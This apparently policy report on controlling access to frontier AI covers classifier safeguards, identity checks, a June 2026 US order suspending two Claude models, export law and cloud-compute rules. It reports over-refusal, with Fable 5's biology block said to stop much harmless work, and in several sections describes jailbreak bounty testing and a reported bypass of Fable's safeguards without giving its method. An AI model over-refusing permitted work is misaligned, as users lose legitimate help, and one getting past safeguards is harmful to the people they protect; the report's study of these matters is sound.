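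Automated screening is meant to catch individual dangerous requests. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from replying. Before the launch of Fable 5, outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards on many different requests. They found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic concedes that preventing all such techniques is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. The government institute's progress deserves particular weight because most of the published results come from Anthropic or testers it engaged.

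A classifier that reads one request at a time can miss a job that somebody has split into harmless-looking pieces. Providers therefore keep logs and look for patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* introduced 30-day retention of all prompts and answers on these models from 9 June 2026. This mainly affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Logs help investigators reconstruct an attack and engineers fix the classifier, but providers cannot recall an answer they have already sent.

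A person whose account is suspended may return under another name or go to another company. Identity checks matter most for delaying such returns, since a banned customer will take longer to find a new passport than a new email address.

### A screen that is right 99 times in 100

Malicious users are hard to identify partly because they are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to people who intend serious harm, and its screen catches 99 per cent of those accounts while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the others. The screen would flag 990 malicious accounts and about 100,000 others. These figures are invented and assume a more accurate screen than is likely in practice.

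If 1,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are malicious, a screen that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent accounts will flag 990 malicious accounts and 99,990 innocent ones. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would shut out about 101 innocent customers for each malicious one. For half of the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 10,000.

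The result depends on what counts as a test. If the 1 per cent error rate applied to each request and the errors were independent, an innocent developer who sent 100 requests would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, errors cluster, so a nurse asking about overdoses might set off the screen repeatedly while a bookkeeper might never set it off. In either case, closing an account after one flag would be a poor rule.

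Providers can reduce the harm from wrongly flagged requests by doing something milder than closing the account, such as passing the request to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 did this in under 5 per cent of sessions. That is not an error rate, because it includes requests that Anthropic meant to catch. Bans at that rate would be intolerable, but a handover is easier to accept because the customer still gets an answer from a slightly older model.

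Another remedy is to ask all the flagged account holders for an ID and proof of their work. Suppose 95 per cent of the innocent ones supply it, and 20 per cent of the malicious ones do so with borrowed or forged papers. The provider then restores about 94,990 innocent accounts and 198 malicious ones. About 5,000 innocent accounts remain blocked, and roughly one blocked account in seven is now malicious. However, the provider now blocks only 792 of the 1,000 malicious accounts, down from 990.

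The improvement comes entirely from the gap between the pass rates of 95 and 20 per cent. If malicious customers passed as often as honest ones, the check would leave the proportion of malicious accounts among those blocked unchanged. If they always passed, it would restore every malicious account and keep out only innocent people who had lost a passport or given up on the form. An intelligence agency with a front company may pass almost every time, while a teenager with a stolen card number probably will not, so identity checks help more against opportunists than against the best-prepared opponents.

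### What the law requires

Apart from a government order in June 2026, which closed two Claude models to foreign nationals, the restrictions described here are largely company policy. They include OpenAI's verification of organisations, the access tiers and the 30-day logs. The ownership rule is also company policy, because in 2025 no general American law forbade selling model access to an ordinary Chinese-owned company. American sanctions account for part of the regional restrictions, since they forbid companies to provide most services to certain countries and to people on a government list. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require them to check passports.

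Companies can change such policies quickly, which is useful when a new model turns out to be more dangerous than the last, but this flexibility leaves customers with few rights against them. Anthropic offers an appeal form to people whose accounts it has closed, and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw cybersecurity access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The government takes part in reviews for the highest tier. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days with better evidence.

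Banks must follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to establish who a customer is, and who owns it, before serving it. American officials have proposed a version for cloud companies. A KYC law for model APIs would set minimum checks for every provider under the same government, so a customer could not escape them by moving to a less careful company. It could also let providers warn one another about customers they had banned. Regulators could inspect the records and fine a provider that had kept none. American banks must generally identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company that opens an account. With that threshold, a provider would have to identify the 45 per cent owner of the Singapore company, but somebody would still have to decide whether to refuse the company.

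Such a law could also require protections for customers that are otherwise left to each company's discretion. It could limit how long providers keep ID images, require them to give reasons when they reject someone, and allow appeals to someone outside the company. But a KYC law would identify account holders without revealing what they intend to do, and it would not affect models that people run themselves.

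A legal duty to verify customers would be much easier to defend if it covered only the most dangerous capabilities rather than every chatbot account. If the law made the provider in the example verify all 10 million customers, and 5 per cent of the honest ones failed or gave up, it would exclude almost 500,000 people. Checking only the flagged accounts excluded about 5,000.

### Privacy, small developers and blocked research

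Identity checks create a collection of passport and face images that someone has to protect. For Anthropic, that is Persona, an outside verification company, though Anthropic can look at the records when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not copy the images or train models on them, and that it passes identity data to others only where the law requires it. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reported that users on social media were worried about Persona because of an earlier reported exposure of ID images. It also pointed out that chatbots had until then allowed people to ask questions under a pseudonym. Without that option, someone with a question about an illness or a violent partner may decide not to ask it, even if no files were ever stolen. The best reply is that Anthropic asks for documents only in certain cases, but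 this would no longer hold if the checks spread to ordinary use.

Businesses had a separate objection to the logs. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that safety monitoring now sat close to possible government access. Anthropic had promised not to train on the records, to log each time a person looked at them and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. In September 2026 it announced safeguards for businesses that it considered equivalent to keeping no data, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that a few customers were testing a system that runs the automated monitoring on records in their own storage. The test suggests that a provider can look for misuse without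 holding everybody's prompts, but so far the benefit goes to large companies.

Small developers have the least help when an identity check goes wrong, whereas a large company would probably have an account manager to call. In the OpenAI forum post *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card. The card was in Chinese and the account in English, so the system reported a mismatch and locked the form. The developer then corrected the account to match a passport but could not try again, and support sent what looked like automatic replies. Another user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screenshot instead of a photograph of the card and found the organisation ineligible for a second attempt. People write on such forums because something has failed, so these posts cannot show how common the problem is, but they show that an honest customer can lose access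 over a formality.

The higher tiers also favour established firms. A small testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. Without that or a similar credential, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work for clients. However, ordinary secure programming needs no verification, and individuals may apply for Defense Access, with Anthropic aiming to decide those applications within two days. This answers the complaint for most programmers, but not for independent researchers who write exploits to get flaws fixed.

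Researchers object that the checks obstruct the people who make systems safer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic admitted that it had made Fable 5's biology block broader than it wanted, sending most requests in the field to the weaker model, so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. It reported about 55 per cent fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 and claimed that the safeguards were equally robust. If both claims are right, more than half of the blocks on Fable 5.1 were unnecessary. The improvement came within about ten weeks, which supports Anthropic's promise to narrow the screens, but it also shows that a cautious first version can stop a lot of harmless work.

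Verification does not solve the problem of access for researchers who lack a recognised employer or a record of commercial work. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supported giving academics structured access so that people outside the companies could examine industry models. It also asked how to keep such programmes from entrenching existing inequalities, and recommended common procedures for granting access, perhaps through the NAIRR, an American programme that provides researchers with AI resources. Currently, a researcher who wants to test the safety of several companies' models has to meet each company's requirements separately, and each company decides whether to admit someone who may publish faults in its models.

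## The June 2026 order that closed two Claude models to foreign nationals

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The United States had never before used export law to control access to an AI model, and no court has ruled on whether the law allows it.

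### From a voluntary scheme to a shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to S&P Global (2026), it told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

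Anthropic released its two models a week later, on 9 June. It released Fable to the public and the less restricted Mythos to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government knew of their report by 12 June.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter did not explain the danger, which officials had described to the company only orally. Anthropic understood them to mean the reported method of bypassing the safeguards. Lutnick also threatened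 criminal charges if the company disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relayed Bloomberg's account of the letter.

Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers but left its other models running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

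### The exemptions and the withdrawal

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter's terms. An annex listed the institutions, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The government had earlier worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The letter did not mention Fable, so the public still had neither model.

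On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying it did so at the government's request. It called this a "short-term step" towards wider release while it and the government worked out a repeatable process. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. Semafor described them as government-approved, which goes further than OpenAI's statement. Either way, a scheme that the executive order had called voluntary was already affecting who received a rival's model.

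Commerce lifted the controls on both Claude models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to screen requests and said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company admitted that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, tell it quickly about significant ways around the company's safeguards, and provide computing power for government testing and research. Some of these promises extended work Anthropic was already doing. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Although the licence requirement no longer applied, Anthropic said it was still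 coordinating with the government on giving Mythos to more partners at home and abroad.

### Whether using a model can be an export

Export controls usually apply to goods such as chips and machine tools, and to the technical knowledge needed to make or use them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It sets most restrictions through published regulations, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. BIS had often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the breadth of the June 2026 letter was unprecedented.

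*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the two powers Lutnick cited. A section of the 2018 act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported ability to support cyberattacks gave some factual basis for that risk. But the regulation applies only to listed countries, while the letter covered companies incorporated abroad and anyone, whether Canadian or Russian, who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

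Both powers concern exports and similar transfers, so the order also depended on treating the use of a hosted model as an export or similar transfer. When the bookkeeping firm in Lisbon sends a request to a data centre in Virginia, it gets back the text of a payment reminder, but the model's parameters stay in Virginia. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that the government might try to control as exports.

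The parameters are the easiest to fit into the law because they are the technology itself. Ordinary users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on parameters would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. The "deemed export" rule would apply the control even to staff in San Francisco, because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Rozenshtein warned that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

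Some of a model's answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define to include information needed to develop, produce or use controlled goods. Instructions for operating a controlled cyberattack tool could qualify, but a payment reminder would not. This theory might justify controlling particular kinds of answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter named the models themselves and identified no controlled goods that their answers would help anyone make.

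Treating access itself as an export would justify the whole order, but this reading has the least support. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies widely relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

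Commerce could reply that enough answers can reveal much of a model's ability. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and Anthropic itself had accused Chinese laboratories of using it to copy Claude's capabilities. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. If regulators tolerate that risk, the essay argues, the similar risk of distillation is a weak reason to count mere use of a model as a release. Distillation also requires a very large number of questions, so it might justify limits on customers who send millions of requests, but hardly a ban on the firm in Lisbon.

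A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, also counts against Commerce, because it would give BIS power over remote access. Unpassed bills are weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes propose them only to remove doubt. BIS's own support for the bill is stronger evidence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had urged Congress to pass it, and BIS would have had less reason to do so if it already had the power.

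The lawyers' judgements partly reflect whether they had been able to read the letter. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, though he already doubted that remote use was an export. Mayer Brown and the Harvard essay, both written after the text was available, found the order novel and its basis uncertain. The government's position was strongest on Anthropic employees who could handle the models' parameters and weakest on ordinary customers abroad, who were far more numerous.

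### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic obeyed the order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the order and block its enforcement. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, was building its product on Fable and employed developers who worked from Canada.

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which authorises many American sanctions. The company also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, but the export statute exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary review under that act. Legion's better argument was that Congress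 had never given Commerce this power. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company contended that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. It also argued that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which the emergency powers act protects from presidential control.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on these claims. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". An order like this is difficult to test in court because it can take effect and end within weeks, after which a judge can do little for the people it harmed.

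### The argument over the danger

Much of the disagreement concerned how serious the reported bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that someone could use the bypass to make a cyberweapon work. On his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the order as a last resort. A senior official told Fox Business much the same (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

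The government had reason to act before it knew everything. Fable was three days old, and nobody could be sure on 12 June that the technique would stay narrow. Fable also shared its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. A serious failure of Fable's safeguards would therefore have mattered more than the same failure in a weaker system. Just Security suggested that, without broader safety regulation, Commerce might be limited to one-off private directives.

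Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had produced only minor results. The company later tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. It also argued that every provider's safeguards have narrow gaps, and that recalling models over them would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic had acknowledged such gaps in its own safeguards at launch.

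Most of the detailed public evidence on the severity of the bypass supports Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The company says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that the centre does such assessments. If Anthropic reported the researchers' view accurately, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the government had treated as too weak.

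The government's procedure is harder to defend than its caution. In a letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), two House members from each party asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all to the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the emerging-technology section requires. Kessler told the committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications receive. That may be enough for the military-intelligence rule, which provides for such letters, but it does not settle whether Commerce followed the process required for the emerging-technology power.

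The order also raised suspicions that Anthropic was being singled out. The government was reportedly not planning similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. None of this proves the security concern was false, but public criteria would have made it easier to tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment. Anthropic had said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived.

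### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Whether the order met the condition of no other route depends on what the government was trying to prevent. People who wanted only what Amazon's researchers had obtained could turn to other models, including a Chinese one that the order did not cover. But no public model matched the full capabilities of Mythos, and when OpenAI released its newest model on 26 June, only selected partners could use it. The order therefore made more sense as a precaution against a wider failure of the safeguards than as a response to the results in the report.

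The government could close the models within hours, on an untested legal argument, because one company controlled access to them and was subject to American law. Customers could get Fable from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but Lutnick had to write only to Anthropic to close all these routes. Anthropic's offices and executives were within reach of American prosecutors, so it had to take the threat seriously even if the legal theory was wrong. A court challenge would have taken time, and each foreign user Anthropic served in the meantime might have counted as an offence.

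Anthropic could not identify foreign nationals because the interface did not show users' citizenship, on which the order depended. An internet address suggests where a user is, and a payment card may show where they bank, but neither reveals citizenship. A rule based on location would have wrongly admitted a Canadian nurse working in Boston and wrongly blocked an American student in Berlin. Business accounts were harder still, since Anthropic might know that a customer was an American company without knowing the nationality of the employee typing the request, as was the case with Legion.

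The penalties also pushed Anthropic towards a complete shutdown. It risked prosecution if it gave a foreign national access, but the order imposed no penalty for refusing an American. Anthropic therefore had reason to refuse anyone whose nationality it was unsure of, which included almost all its users.

The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka argued that the shutdown would have been far smaller if Anthropic had collected its users' nationality, and called this an uncomfortable irony for a company that had tried to protect privacy. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed controls based on nationality. Nationality records would have let Anthropic keep serving many Americans, but it would have had to collect and protect proof of citizenship for a service that it said had reached hundreds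 of millions of people. Nationality would also have been a poor guide to danger, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or use an American's account, and most foreign users had no connection with any such service.

The government solved the problem for Mythos on 26 June by exempting a list of institutions, which Anthropic could check customers against. The exemptions also covered the institutions' foreign employees, so nobody had to ask for their passports. This suited Mythos, which had always gone to a small number of known organisations, but it would not have worked for a public product. For Fable, a new classifier assessed users' requests rather than their identities, which brought the control closer to the danger the government had cited. Everybody could use Fable again, but it refused harmless programming requests more often.

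### What has followed

Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of advanced models, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A developer can still legally decline to show the government its model early, but since June it has had to consider that the next letter might cover its model.

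No public rule on access to hosted models appears to have followed the order by early December 2026. The closest measure is a November BIS rule on remote use of advanced chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this rule also formally removed a listed control on the parameters of advanced models, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. American export law therefore no longer lists model parameters, which lawyers find easier to classify as technology than any other part of a model. Commerce has neither repeated nor renounced its claim that using a model can be an export.

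Mayer Brown had suggested a more open method. BIS's published control list has a category for new technologies that the agency has not yet classified, and BIS could use it to specify the technical characteristics of the models that concern it. Developers would then know before a release whether they needed a licence. Listing the models this way would not establish that remote use is an export, so Congress or a court would still have to settle that question.

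## Control over rented computing power

The Commerce Department struggled to justify the June order partly because customers of a hosted model receive only its answers. The chips that compute those answers are physical goods, and BIS has restricted exports of the most powerful ones since 2022. But a company that cannot buy such chips can often rent them by the hour in another country. The American government has tried in several ways to make the owners and sellers of chips find out who is renting them. Its most ambitious rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers data centres everywhere outside the United States.

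### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than the other two. Outsiders can detect it, because thousands of chips running for months need a large building, cooling and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold it, because a chip can only be in one place, whereas people can copy and share data and algorithms. Regulators can measure it by counting chips of known speed. Its supply also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

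Leaks also do less damage with chips than with model files. A smuggled chip adds only its own capacity, while one leaked copy of a model can supply everybody. This advantage disappears once a customer has finished training a model, because the customer then holds parameters that anyone can copy and run on far less hardware. Cutting off access to the chips at that point does not undo the training. Control over compute therefore affects who can make an advanced model more than who can use one afterwards.

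Renting adds many more gatekeepers. A handful of companies make the chips, but many operators around the world own data centres full of them, and each decides whom to serve.

### What a cloud company can learn about its customers

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out compute to run know-your-customer checks, as banks do. The cloud company would verify the identity of any customer using enough compute to develop a frontier model, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can set and monitor how much compute a customer gets and stop the service at any time, while a seller has little say in what a buyer does with the chips. They wanted officials to keep revising the compute threshold for these checks so that ordinary customers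 would not be burdened, and they thought other countries would need to adopt the scheme too.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed four roles for compute providers. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they record who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they check a customer's identity or a customer's claim to a regulator, such as that a training run stayed below a reporting threshold. As enforcers, they refuse or cut off a customer who breaks the rules, for example by running a model without a required licence. Airlines similarly check passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding when the law requires it.

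Providers can do much of this without reading a customer's data. Suppose a provider's billing records show that a customer rented 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. Each chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the customer cannot have used more than about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a quarter of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

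Basic technical data could also help a provider tell training from other work. Training a large model usually keeps many chips busy at a steady rate for weeks while they constantly exchange data, whereas the load from a chatbot's users rises and falls during the day. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably develop ways to classify such workloads, but left open how well these would work if a customer disguised its activity. But a provider cannot learn what data a model trained on, or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing", in which the hardware shields the data from the provider, might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

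Two problems limit the scheme even when the checks work. A customer who splits a job among several providers shows each of them only part of it, so someone has to combine the providers' records. Many of the largest AI developers also own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do, so a provider would be checking itself or a major customer. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted the duties to cover a company's internal use of compute, but this would rely on self-reporting, which they had hoped to improve on. A regulator would need its own inspectors for those firms.

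### American policy from 2024 to early 2026

In January 2024 BIS proposed a version of these checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, drawing on a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rent American servers and on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and tell the government when one of those customers trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Soon afterwards, Heim and colleagues suggested also covering domestic customers who used compute at frontier levels, since a dangerous model could as easily come from an American company. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before BIS had made the proposal final.

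In the Biden administration's last week, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models. The control on parameters also restricted chip rentals, as National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains. A Chinese company that trained a powerful model on rented chips would end up with its parameters. BIS presumed that certain rental services would lead to an unauthorised export of parameters, so cloud companies could not safely offer them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, including its restriction on rentals.

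Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Operators there built data centres to supply computing power to China. Some of the chips probably also reached China illegally, but renting gave customers much of the same benefit without the risk.

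The government then loosened the controls on sales. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews applications to export certain chips to China and Macau. Sellers could ship a product there only up to half the volume they shipped to customers in the United States. The revision also requires the company receiving the chips to run "rigorous" KYC procedures that stop unauthorised parties from using them remotely. This makes buyers in China responsible for screening their own users, in a country where American officials have little power to inspect. The condition gives BIS grounds to refuse the next shipment, but only if it learns of a breach.

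In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips still covered foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other restricted countries (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to receive the chips, but it remained unsettled until November whether it needed one to rent them.

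### The rule of November 2026

BIS responded on 15 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule whose stated purpose is to stop companies from restricted countries using American chips abroad to train advanced models. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order replaced the term in official use. Unusually for an agency describing its own regulation, BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign that departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

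The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence, in certain circumstances, to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre or to transfer them within a foreign country. The requirement applies only if the person sending or transferring them has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 of aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to or for a restricted company. A restricted company is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and some seldom mentioned in this debate, such as Haiti and Lebanon. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can need a licence without being certain.

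TPP measures a chip's speed as the number of calculations it can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Some calculations use a rounded speed of 989, which gives 15,824, but this only raises the number of chips a data centre needs to cross the threshold from 758 to 759. BIS did not say how much hardware its threshold represents, so the estimates below come from National Law Review.

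| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a small cluster by the standards of leading AI companies. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶, the level at which Biden's 2023 order had required developers to report a training run. A restricted company just under the threshold therefore could not train a frontier model from scratch in a useful time, but it could adapt an existing model or run one for many customers. BIS set the threshold low partly because it intended to cover running models as well as training them.

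The threshold is also less than half the allowance in the 2025 rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts that allowance at 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. But the old allowance counted chips shipped to a buyer, while the new threshold counts the capacity that restricted companies can use, whoever owns the chips.

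### How the rule would work for one operator

Suppose a company in Johor, Malaysia, owns 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese online retailer. The subsidiary is a restricted company because its ultimate parent is Chinese. Its 500 chips come to about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If it later asks for 800 chips in total, they would come to about 12.7 million TPP, and the Johor company would need a licence before agreeing.

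BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even when the chips have not moved and still belong to the same company. This applies to whoever holds the chips, even if someone else imported them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the operator also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. Building the chips into a Malaysian server therefore does not exempt them.

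The operator might try to supply the extra 300 chips from a second site in Thailand. If the two sites share resources and balance work between them as one system, even if only a digital connection links them, BIS counts them as "linked data centers" and adds their chips together. But the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, and the accounts of the rule describe no cap on one customer's total across unconnected operators. The retailer could apparently rent 500 chips in Johor and 500 more from an unrelated company in Jakarta. That would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it would work well enough for running a chatbot.

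Two restricted companies might each rent 400 chips from the Johor operator. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer on whether their shares count together. A cautious operator would add them up and tell the second customer that the first had used most of the allowance.

The retailer could keep its 800 chips without a licence if it used them only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks or suggests products or content to users. BIS does not consider such tools a comparable threat to national security. The arrangement must be reported. If the same chips also wrote the product descriptions, the retailer would lose the exception, because BIS excludes systems that generate new content. An operator who cannot see what a customer is running would have to take the customer's word that the chips only make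 recommendations, or find technical signs that distinguish the two uses.

The rule also covers restricted companies that never deal with the operator. A Japanese laboratory might rent the chips and use them to train or supply a model for the Chinese retailer. BIS counts that as compute provided "for" a restricted company if the person supplying the chips knows about it. The operator therefore has reason to ask its customers about their own customers, but existing contracts may give it no right to an answer.

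### Sellers as gatekeepers

Most of the data centres are foreign and BIS cannot easily inspect them, so it puts much of the burden of checking on whoever sells them chips. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a seller must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether any customer has owners or controllers in a restricted country. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. A sale therefore does not normally go ahead if a foreign operator fails to provide this information.

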